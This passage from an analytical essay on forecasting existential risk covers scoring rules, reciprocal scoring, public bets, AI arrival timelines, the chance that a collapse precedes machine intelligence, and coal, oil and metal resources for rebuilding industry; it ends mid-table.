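These results weaken the usual appeals to authority. People who prefer the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe tend to cite their record, while people who prefer the experts' higher estimates cite their knowledge. But on the XPT's near-term questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were. So each group's figure for 2050 has to be judged by the reasons behind it rather than by who gave it. Not everyone's opinion is equally good, though, since the public's forecasts were much less accurate.

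### Why rare events teach slowly

More waiting will help less than one might hope. Suppose one forecaster gives a nuclear catastrophe before 2045 a 1% chance and another gives it 5%, as the median superforecaster and the median expert did in the survey by Williams and colleagues. Then suppose that 2045 arrives without a catastrophe. The first forecaster had given that outcome 99% and the second 95%, so the odds in favour of the 1% forecast rise by a factor of

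$$\frac{0.99}{0.95}\approx 1.04$$

Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now put the probabilities at 51% and 49%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 73 quiet periods of the same length in a row, or about 1,500 years. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of five in the other direction.

The Brier score runs into the same trouble.

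| Forecast | Score if there is no catastrophe | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

If the true chance is 5%, the person who said 5% will outscore the person who said 1% by an average of 0.0016 per forecast over many repetitions. But 2045 will happen only once, and on a single outcome the person who said 1% has a 95% chance of getting the better score. Anyone who said 0% will probably score best.

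In 1997 Tetlock also asked his forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the 25 years to 2022, the nuclear experts gave an average of 11% and the non-experts 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts got better scores. But that outcome was only about 1.09 times (0.89/0.82) as likely under the experts' forecast as under the non-experts'. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores as if a nuclear war had begun between 1997 and 2007. The experts then scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, where lower is better, so a single war would have reversed their ranking.

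For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, someone who says 0.01% instead of 1% loses only an extra 0.02 if the catastrophe comes. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. This gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to dismiss a risk, but it doesn't make anyone learn faster. After a 2045 without a catastrophe, the 1% and 5% forecasters' penalties would differ by ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04, which reflects the same 4% difference between the probabilities they gave to that outcome.

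### Rewarding people for predicting each other

For dates after 2030, the XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*). Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, split them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to match them is to try to forecast accurately yourself.

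Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can agree on a bad answer. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster whom the others trust to do the serious modelling is enough to rule out the first two answers. But they have to assume that everyone who does this work expects the others to reach the same number. That assumption looks wrong for existential risk, since people in the XPT worked for months and still disagreed.

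Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten outcomes, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for being accurate, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest by lottery. On the main measure, people rewarded for matching the panel were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, matching the panel worked slightly less well.

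That is encouraging, but the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize. People who tried to match them were therefore predicting forecasts closely tied to real outcomes, and the answers were known within the month. In the XPT, the groups predicted each other's forecasts for 2050 and 2100, and no payment depended on what would actually happen. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, also notes that the experiment used a separate panel instead of having two groups predict each other, and warns that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

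Under reciprocal scoring, even a participant who doesn't cheat has a reason to ignore something that others don't know. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works for facts, such as one reported in an article in an obscure language, but less well for unusual judgements. A participant who saw in 2022 that AI would soon reach gold-medal standard in mathematics would have lost points by saying so, because the other participants thought it very unlikely.

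The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring also gave lower risks. Hadshar reports median estimates of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2050. Among AI experts, the median was 0.5% for the top fifth of scorers and 5% for the whole group. Among superforecasters, the figures were 0.46% and 0.73%. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to prefer the lower numbers.

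A high reciprocal score, which forecasters earn by predicting other forecasters' answers, isn't a strong reason to trust a forecast. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them know each other and have discussed forecasts together for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. So a high score may largely reflect knowing how superforecasters think, which is easier for someone who thinks like them. Reciprocal scoring probably makes people work harder, but it can't show that a whole community is wrong.

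In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue more modestly that the method could save a great many lives even if its gains are small and limited to the next one to five years.

### Early indicators

Another way to avoid waiting until 2050 is to find an earlier event that would show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events in its later project on AI, but the participants expected even the most informative one to leave nearly all of their disagreement unresolved.

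An indicator is useful only if it could plausibly go either way and the result would change people's minds. One indicator was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, or a body like it, would conclude by 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's account that the sceptics said this conclusion would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave it only about a 1% chance of happening, so on average they expected it to move their estimate by about 0.01 percentage points.

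An early indicator also has to be related to what people disagree about. The spread of nuclear weapons did not meet this condition for nuclear war in Tetlock's 1997 group, where people who expected more countries to get the bomb were no more likely than the others to expect a war. The correlations were close to zero for every time span up to 100 years. A new nuclear state would therefore have settled an argument about proliferation without helping to settle the one about war.

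We might also give more weight to forecasters with better early records, such as the nuclear experts in the 1997 group, who did better than the non-experts on the questions that have resolved. This would make almost no difference to the estimated chance of nuclear use by 2047, which the experts put at 29% and the non-experts at 30%. But the experts expected less of that risk to fall before 2022, so their figures imply about a 20% chance between 2022 and 2047, compared with about 15% for the non-experts. There were only 11 experts and their answers varied widely, so I would not read much into this gap.

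### Conditional questions

A single probability may not show the reasoning behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give North Korea an 18% chance of having nuclear weapons within ten years. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of building a bomb. The other puts these chances at 90% and 20%. The regime did survive, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The two 18% forecasts earn the same score, and only separate questions about the regime and the bomb would show that the first person was badly wrong about the regime and the second about the bomb.

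People who answer a conditional question also commit to revising their forecast once the condition is resolved. For example, the experts' answers about Taiwan in the survey by Williams and colleagues imply that their 5% estimate of a nuclear catastrophe should rise to about 10% if China invades by 2030 and fall to about 3.3% if it doesn't, before adjusting for the years that have passed. In 2030 anyone can check whether the experts revised their estimate this way. That would test their consistency but not whether 10% or 3.3% was right.

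Conditional forecasts can mislead people who read them as statements about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask orders in an epidemic. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives could still predict more deaths if there is an order, because governments are more likely to order masks when an epidemic is bad. The same could happen with the secure communications network between nuclear states that Williams and colleagues asked about. If governments would build the network only after a severe crisis, war might be more likely in futures with the network than in those without it, even if the network itself reduced the risk.

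To get round this, Karger and colleagues ask people to suppose that someone puts the policy in place immediately, with everything else unchanged. They tried this during the COVID-19 pandemic with two teams of a dozen strong forecasters, who estimated how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect American deaths. The two teams' estimates largely agreed. But nobody can observe the same country at the same time both with and without a policy, so the researchers had to use reciprocal scoring despite its problems.

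### Betting on the end of the world

A bet makes people put money behind their opinions. In principle it also makes them agree in advance on what would count as being wrong, though this is harder than it sounds.

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a $400 bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future. As UnHerd quotes it, Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to fall within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. According to Ostertag's blog, the two men named the health agencies whose figures would count and said that casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack.

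COVID-19 then killed more than a million people in 2020 alone. Rees should win if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker should win if it spread naturally from animals, unless careless handling of wild animals also counts as bioerror. When Rees (2021) returned to the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, six months after the deadline, the two men still had not agreed on a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, expected Rees to have to pay but thought this would be the wrong result. Nobody doubted the pandemic or the number of casualties, but the bet depended on a cause that investigators might never establish. The two sides in a bet on collapse could also disagree about whether the collapse had happened.

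Extinction is easier to define than collapse, but nobody would be left to collect on a bet that it will happen. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) solved this in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, by paying him $100 at the start. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that the optimist has to pay first so that the pessimist can enjoy the money before the world ends. They agreed that the world has not ended if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth.

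We can't infer a probability from these terms alone, because interest matters a lot over 13 years. Ignoring interest, the terms are attractive to anyone who gives the end of the world more than a 50% chance. But doubling the money in that time is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 6% above inflation should accept even if they think the risk is zero. A pessimist who sets the money aside to repay it gains very little from having it early, and one who spends it may be unable to repay it in 2030.

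A shorter bet for more money is better evidence of what the bettors believe. Greg Colbourn, who had already accepted a $250 version of Caplan's bet, agreed to a larger one that his opponent describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. The opponent, who put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, paid €10,000 in 2024. Colbourn or his heirs must pay back €20,000 plus inflation if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. That is about 20% a year above inflation, which few people would accept unless they thought they might not have to pay. But the €10,000 went to a campaign Colbourn supports, PauseAI, which opposes the development of advanced AI, so he may also have valued the publicity.

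None of these bets would settle an argument about collapse. If a war in 2028 destroyed industry everywhere and left a hundred million people farming by hand, Caplan would win his bet with Yudkowsky. But there would be no price index for adjusting the $200 he was owed, and probably no bank to transfer it.

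## Which comes first, collapse or machine intelligence

The risk that a collapse will prevent machine intelligence depends partly on how long machine intelligence takes to arrive. Forecasts range from a few years to most of a century.

### When machine intelligence might arrive

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The group forecasts two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the transition to machine intelligence.

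In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group's forecast moved slightly earlier in August, when Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

The August forecast relies most on "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

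$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

which leads to the spring of 2028. The starting value is very uncertain, though. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave 4, which is probably too high because employees tend to overrate the help they get. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to the spring of 2030. The group also tried extrapolating company revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and got similar dates. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the same people chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods.

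These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. They leave out government restrictions and, presumably, wars that cut off the supply of chips, so machine intelligence could arrive later than forecast.

In July 2026, the median forecast among Metaculus users for the arrival of the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, a system has to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert questioners, do well on written exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. A system could meet these criteria and still be worse than people at many jobs.

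The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose panel answered in April and May, gives later dates and uses a stricter test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

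The experts give even odds of AGI by 2050 only on the assumption that it arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. They therefore put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Without that assumption, their even-odds date is somewhere around 2057.

The panel's date of 2050 may be too late. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model in May, before the survey had closed. The 2022 tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI. But METR's tasks are programming tasks with a clear result, while the panel's definition of machine intelligence also covers the work of judges, managers and teachers. Underestimating progress in programming therefore doesn't prove that 2050 is too late for machine intelligence.

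### The chance that a collapse comes first

A 40% chance of the transition by 2050 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.1% a year, and an even chance by October 2032 corresponds to about 11%. These rates can serve as slow and fast values of *a*, the yearly chance of the transition.

The table below uses two values for *c*, the yearly chance of collapse. The first, 0.14%, matches the tournament superforecasters' 3.4% chance of a global catastrophe over the window, so it is probably too high for a collapse. The second, 1%, is higher than almost every forecaster's estimate except Diamond's.

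Suppose that both rates are constant and that neither event affects the other. The chance that neither has happened after *t* years is $e^{-(a+c)t}$. The chance that a collapse then strikes in the next instant *dt* is *c dt*. Adding up every instant until year *T* gives the chance that a collapse comes first within that time:

$$\int_0^T c\,e^{-(a+c)t}\,dt=\frac{c}{a+c}\left(1-e^{-(a+c)T}\right)$$

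The bracket is the chance that at least one of the two events has happened by year *T*. The fraction is the chance that the earlier of the two was a collapse. For a window of 25 years:

| Yearly chance of the transition | Collapse first, if *c* is 0.14% | Collapse first, if *c* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 2.1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 11% | 1.2% | 8% |

The choice of *c* matters more than the choice of *a*. Raising *a* more than fivefold cuts the risk by only a little over half, because a collapse could still come in the early years. When *c* is small, the risk is nearly *c* times the average wait for machine intelligence, counting only years within the window. That average is 19.4 years at the slow rate and 8.5 at the fast one.

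The formula also gives the chance that a collapse within the window would come before the transition, which is the middle factor in the chain of probabilities for foreclosure. This chance is about 78% at the slow rate and 35% at the fast one, and it hardly changes with *c*.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) used similar rates to estimate how long past trends would remain a useful guide to the effects of science. He put the chance of transformative AI at 1.6% a year, which corresponds to roughly the middle of the range that the funder Open Philanthropy's panel gave for AGI by 2043 (10% to 45%). He added 0.08% a year for extinction from causes other than AI, based on Ord's estimates, and 0.3% for a major break in economic growth, because there has been one in the past 300 years. The total is about 2% a year.

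On Clancy's rates, the world is twenty times as likely to leave its present state through AI as through a non-AI extinction. The formula gives a 1.6% chance that such an extinction comes before AI within 25 years. But he did not include collapses that leave survivors, which are probably much more likely than extinction. Clancy also calculated a total of only 0.05% to 0.7% a year from the 2022 tournament's answers. He chose the higher figure partly because the tournament asked about only a few of the ways the world could change.

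### What constant rates leave out

A constant rate of 11% makes the transition as likely in the first year as in any later year, if it hasn't already happened. It also leaves a 6% chance that the transition still hasn't happened after 25 years. If the transition were instead certain to happen after exactly six years, the median date would be the same, but with *c* at 1%, the chance of collapse first would be 5.8% instead of 8%.

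Forecasters expect the rates to change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts' forecasts imply about 1.7% a year until 2039 and 2.6% a year from then to 2050, so they expect the chance to rise as the technology improves. Halstead's figures for an Automated Coder imply about 24% a year until 2030 but only 13% a year over the following five years. This drop makes sense if current methods will either work soon or run into an obstacle, because each year without success would make an obstacle more likely.

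The formula also assumes that the two events are independent, but a world close to war might be both more likely to collapse and slower to develop AI. Suppose there is an even chance of a dangerous world, where *c* is 1.9% and *a* is 1%, and a calm one, where *c* is 0.1% and *a* is 3.2%. The averages are still 1% for *c* and 2.1% for *a*, but the chance of collapse first is about 18%, compared with 17% from the formula. If instead fast AI makes the world dangerous, and the two values of *a* are swapped, the chance is about 15%. For these numbers, the link between the two rates matters much less than the size of *c*.

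### How a disaster could delay AI without a collapse

A disaster doesn't have to end civilisation to delay machine intelligence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* gives unusually detailed figures for this. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, wrote it in 2023 for an essay contest about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. They required such AI to do physical as well as mental work, and to be in large-scale use by 2043. For each step towards this, they estimated the chance of success if all the earlier steps succeed.

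| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Good, cheap robots are in mass production | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI's own warnings or advice do not delay it | 90% | 95% |
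| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by the end of 2042 at 40%. They thought such a war would have a 75% chance of pushing AGI past the deadline, which gives a 30% chance of derailment. Most of the 40% comes from the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. In 2021 six superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan with at least 100 deaths within five years, which extends to 36% over fifteen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then raised their estimate because they thought progress towards AGI would itself make war more likely.

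They assumed a risk of about 1% a year, or 18% over 20 years, of a pandemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918. They thought most such pandemics would not delay AGI beyond 2042, so they put the chance of such a delay at 5% from natural diseases and another 5% from engineered ones. They put the chance of a depression at 10%, and assumed that half of depressions would delay AGI that long. American patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

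Together, the three kinds of disaster have a 40% chance of derailing AGI. But removing them would raise the final answer only from 0.4% to 0.7%, because the technical steps are so unlikely on these estimates. The 40% is not an estimate of *c*, because it would include a war that delayed AGI from 2040 to 2046 even if every country kept its power stations and universities.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures for 2100 are more relevant to whether a collapse could permanently prevent machine intelligence. They reason that a delay of a few decades would not matter by then, so a disaster would have to leave people permanently unable or unwilling to build AGI. They still give war, pandemic and depression a combined 16% chance of doing this. That seems high, because superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave only a 9% chance of any global catastrophe by 2100, and most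 such catastrophes should not prevent AGI permanently.

#### The objection to multiplying steps

Almost anything looks improbable when it is split into enough steps, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in 2015 the statistician Nate Silver split the race for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Donald Trump a 50% chance at each, and forecast that he had about a 2% chance of winning. But a candidate who had already won five stages would be a strong favourite in the sixth.

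Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this example and say that they avoided the mistake. They assumed, for instance, that a world with AGI algorithms would build chip factories much faster than today's does. They also show that the same method gives 41% for 2100, so it doesn't force a low answer. Their defence is reasonable, but it can't settle how much early AI would speed up the later steps. They expect a modest effect, because steam engines, electricity and computers all helped to produce more of themselves and none caused a sudden jump in growth. The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up AI research a great deal. If it does, success at the first steps makes success at the others much more likely.

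#### The other steps in 2026

The two software steps look more likely than they did in 2023, at least for work done on a computer. The 16% estimate for the cost step looks weaker too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and thought it 80% likely that an AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that. A language model that uses a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) needs only about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second to produce 100 word fragments a second, at two operations per parameter for each fragment. No such model can yet do everything a person can. But if one ten or a hundred times larger could, 16% would be far too low.

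Investors' doubts about whether large chip factories would be profitable also look less serious, because Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Regulation, however, now looks like a real possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median panel estimate of a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Stopping AGI for two decades would take much more than restrictions on individual products.

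Much of the gap between 0.4% and other forecasts comes from the definition. The transition to machine intelligence doesn't require robots, mass production or low cost. Without those three steps, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates give a probability of 9%. If the two software steps were also certain, the probability would be 38%, and the remaining doubt would come entirely from regulation, deliberate delay and disasters. They add that anyone who expects AGI within 5 or 10 years should estimate a much smaller risk of derailment, because there would be less time for a disaster to happen.

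### Losing the chip factories

A war over Taiwan is probably the most likely cause of a long interruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite a figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chip production in 2019. When they wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google designed.

If China captured the factories, it would struggle to keep them running. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said an invasion would make them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for chemicals, spare parts and software. Staff might refuse to work, or either side might sabotage the machines. Even a quick, bloodless conquest would probably lead to sanctions that cut off supplies. Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad could take over some of the work, but they would have little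 spare capacity, and adapting a chip design to another factory's process takes years. AI companies would have to bid against phone makers for the remaining chips.

The superforecasters' five-year period ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, the likely outcome under their 14% forecast. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which slightly reduces the dependence on Taiwan, but removing it would take much more production outside Taiwan.

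An interruption gives a collapse more time to come first. Suppose a war made the transition impossible for the next five years, after which *a* returned to its old value. The war might also raise *c*, but this calculation excludes that effect. If *c* is 1%, the chance of collapse first rises from 17% to 19% when *a* is at the slow rate of 2.1%, and from 8% to 12% when it is at the fast rate of 11%. Losing the factories therefore makes more difference to people who expect machine intelligence soon, because those who expect it around 2057 already thought it probably wouldn't arrive in the next five years.

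A complete five-year halt is also close to the worst case for a war that civilisation survives. Chips already in data centres outside the war zone would keep working, and researchers could keep improving the software that runs on them. The delay to AGI would be short if the existing chips were nearly enough, and long if it needed a hundred times as many. Rebuilding the industry with no working factories anywhere would be much harder, but that problem is part of recovering from a collapse.

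### Shrinking populations

Falling birth rates could slow progress without any disaster. The economist Charles Jones has shown how in a simple model. New ideas come from people, so assume that the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If growth starts at *g* a year and population shrinks at a steady rate *η* (eta), the growth rate shrinks with it, and all future growth in the logarithm of technology adds up to

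$$\int_0^\infty g\,e^{-\eta t}\,dt=\frac{g}{\eta}$$

This amount is finite. If *g* and *η* are both 1%, technology levels off at *e* (about 2.7) times today's productivity. Anything beyond that level would never be reached.

Growth may already depend on sources that will run out. As Clancy reports, Jones attributes about half of the growth in American incomes since the 1950s to temporary gains, such as more years of education and a larger share of people in work. Without them, growth per person would be about 1% a year instead of 2%. If that 1% relied entirely on a growing population, only 0.3% could be counted on in the long run.

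The economist Robin Hanson is more worried about the timing. He argues that innovation will nearly stop, perhaps for centuries, as populations and economies shrink, and that this may happen before machines become as capable as people. He expects growth to return once groups with large families, such as the Amish, make up a large part of humanity. But those groups might not want advanced technology, so AI research might not resume even if the population recovers.

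Population decline is very unlikely to determine whether collapse or machine intelligence comes first in the years before 2050. The United Nations expects world population to keep growing until the 2080s, although it is already falling in China, Japan and South Korea. The number of researchers can also rise while population falls, if more people go to university or more graduates go into research. AI companies employ only a tiny share of the world's scientists, so for now they are more likely to run short of chips than of people.

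Over a longer period the argument is stronger, but only if machine intelligence is hard to build. Suppose *a* stays at 2.1% a year until 2085 and then falls by 1% a year as population shrinks. There is about a 29% chance that nobody has succeeded by 2085 and, if nobody has, a 12% chance that nobody ever does. The chance that the transition never comes, even without a collapse, is therefore about 3.6%. If *a* starts at 11% a year instead, the chance is practically zero. The calculation also leaves out the help that less capable AI could give to a shrinking number of researchers, which may be the best reason to doubt Hanson's conclusion.

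### AI as a cause of collapse

So far, faster AI progress has only reduced the chance that a collapse comes first, by shortening the wait for machine intelligence. But AI could also cause a collapse, and faster progress may make that more likely. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a global catastrophe caused by AI. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers.

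| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed two thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

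Most of the extra risk would come too late to prevent machine intelligence, since the rapid scenario has the transition happening by 2030. Only the 1% risk by 2030 could come before the transition, and some of that presumably comes after. Adding 0.14% a year for other causes until the end of 2030 brings the chance of a catastrophe before the transition to at most about 1.6%, compared with the 2.7% that the two-hazard formula gave for the slow rate of arrival. So rapid progress could make a catastrophe more likely overall but make it less likely that one comes before machine intelligence.

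That result depends on how dangerous AI is before it matches humans. Raising the yearly chance of machine intelligence from 2.1% to 11% cuts the average wait from 19.4 years to 8.5. The shorter wait is no longer an advantage if *c* becomes about 2.3 times as high in the meantime. If *c* starts at 0.14%, that is an increase of about 0.18 percentage points a year, or roughly one chance in 550. An AI that helped a small group make a pathogen could plausibly add that much.

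AI could also raise the risk of collapse by provoking a war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask how Russia or China would react if an American company were about to automate most of the world's work. Their exports would lose much of their value, and they might expect to lose any later war. For a short time, an attack on data centres or chip factories could still stop or delay the automation. Such an attack would be timed to come before the transition to machine intelligence, and if it escalated to nuclear war, it could cause a collapse that prevented the transition for everyone.

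Failures of ordinary AI systems are more likely but much less severe. The Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, most often through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. A bad hurricane does about $100 billion of damage. To become a collapse, such a failure would have to stop power, fuel or food supplies in most countries at once and for long enough that people could not restart them by hand.

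The best-known estimates of the danger from AI are little help here. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects guesses at "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They include 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10% to 20%, says that anybody who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess". People also use the term for different outcomes, from extinction to humans losing control of society, and most have in mind dangers that would come after the transition.

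## Whether industry could be rebuilt without easy fuel and ore

Doubts about rebuilding industry usually start with the fuel and ore already used. In *Of Men and Galaxies*, Hoyle (1964) argued that if humans failed, no other species, "however competent", could take over without coal, oil and high-grade ores. He made this "one-shot" argument in reply to the comforting idea that another species would take over, and wrote that the same would be true on any other planet.

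Hoyle's conclusion follows only if the deposits are gone, industry can't start without them, and nothing else could replace them. He gave no figures for the deposits in that passage and assumed the other two conditions. Whether these conditions hold varies a good deal between coal, oil, metals and fertiliser.

### Coal

Coal matters most because it supplied most of the heat for the first industrial revolution and later most of the power. Hoyle was wrong to think it was running out. People now mine nearly nine billion tonnes a year, about three times as much as in 1964, and proven reserves are still a little over a trillion tonnes. Another 25 years at this rate would use up about a fifth of them.

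Reserve figures aren't very reliable, though. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, a critique of the coal assumptions in climate scenarios, notes that estimates of recoverable coal fell by two-thirds in about thirty years, even though coal prices doubled, which should have made more coal worth mining. If the estimates fell by two-thirds again, 25 years of mining at today's rate would use more than 60% of the reduced total. *Climate change and longtermism*, a report that began as research for a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a range of 1 to 3 trillion tonnes for the carbon in all recoverable fossil fuels.

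Survivors could use only the coal they could reach. In the United States, which has the largest reserves, roughly two-fifths of the recoverable coal is close enough to the surface for open-cast mining, in which miners remove the earth above a seam instead of tunnelling to it. That is about 100 billion tonnes, enough to match Britain's annual output in 1850 for some 2,000 years.

The 1850 comparison comes from Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who published an old draft on recovery from collapse with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She points out that one surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced a century into its industrial revolution.

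The comparison overstates the mine's usefulness a little. Wyoming coal contains less energy per tonne than British coal, so the mine's output probably held about one and a half times as much energy as Britain's. The coal is also unsuitable for making coke, the hard baked coal that iron furnaces burn, and the nearest big cities are hundreds of kilometres away. The operators reach the seam with enormous excavators, which survivors would not have. People with shovels and carts would have to start where a seam comes to the surface, and would dig far less.

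Survivors of a collapse would still have plenty of coal to mine. Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist and author of *The Knowledge*, a handbook for restarting civilisation, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a lot of coal remains near the surface in China and Russia. Britain has mined most of its shallowest coal, so a second industrial revolution would probably begin somewhere else.

### Oil and gas

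Hoyle was closer to the truth about oil. In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil 21 metres down in Pennsylvania, using a steam engine and an iron pipe. The Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in 2010, floated in 1,500 metres of water above a well that went about four kilometres below the seabed. Much of America's oil and gas now comes from shale, a rock so dense that the fuel can't flow through it. Drillers bore down two or three kilometres, turn the drill sideways, and pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock. This takes strong steel pipe, powerful pumps and instruments that can steer a drill bit from far above. Gas also needs sealed pipelines and compressors.

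So survivors would need an industrial economy before they could reach most of the remaining oil. A few old, shallow wells would still yield some barrels a day. Dartnell also mentions the oil in refinery tanks, but the tanks might leak or burn long before anyone was ready to use it.

Industrialisation didn't depend on oil the first time. Britain had factories, steamships and thousands of kilometres of railway before Edwin Drake drilled his oil well in Pennsylvania in 1859. The lack of easy oil would matter later, when people wanted tractors, lorries and aircraft. Even then they could make liquid fuel from coal, as Germany did in the Second World War, though it would cost much more than fuel made from oil.

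### Metal from ruined cities

Mining doesn't destroy metal. It moves it from the ground into buildings, vehicles and wires, usually in a far purer form than any ore.

| Metal | Typical ore today | What ruins contain |
|---|---|---|
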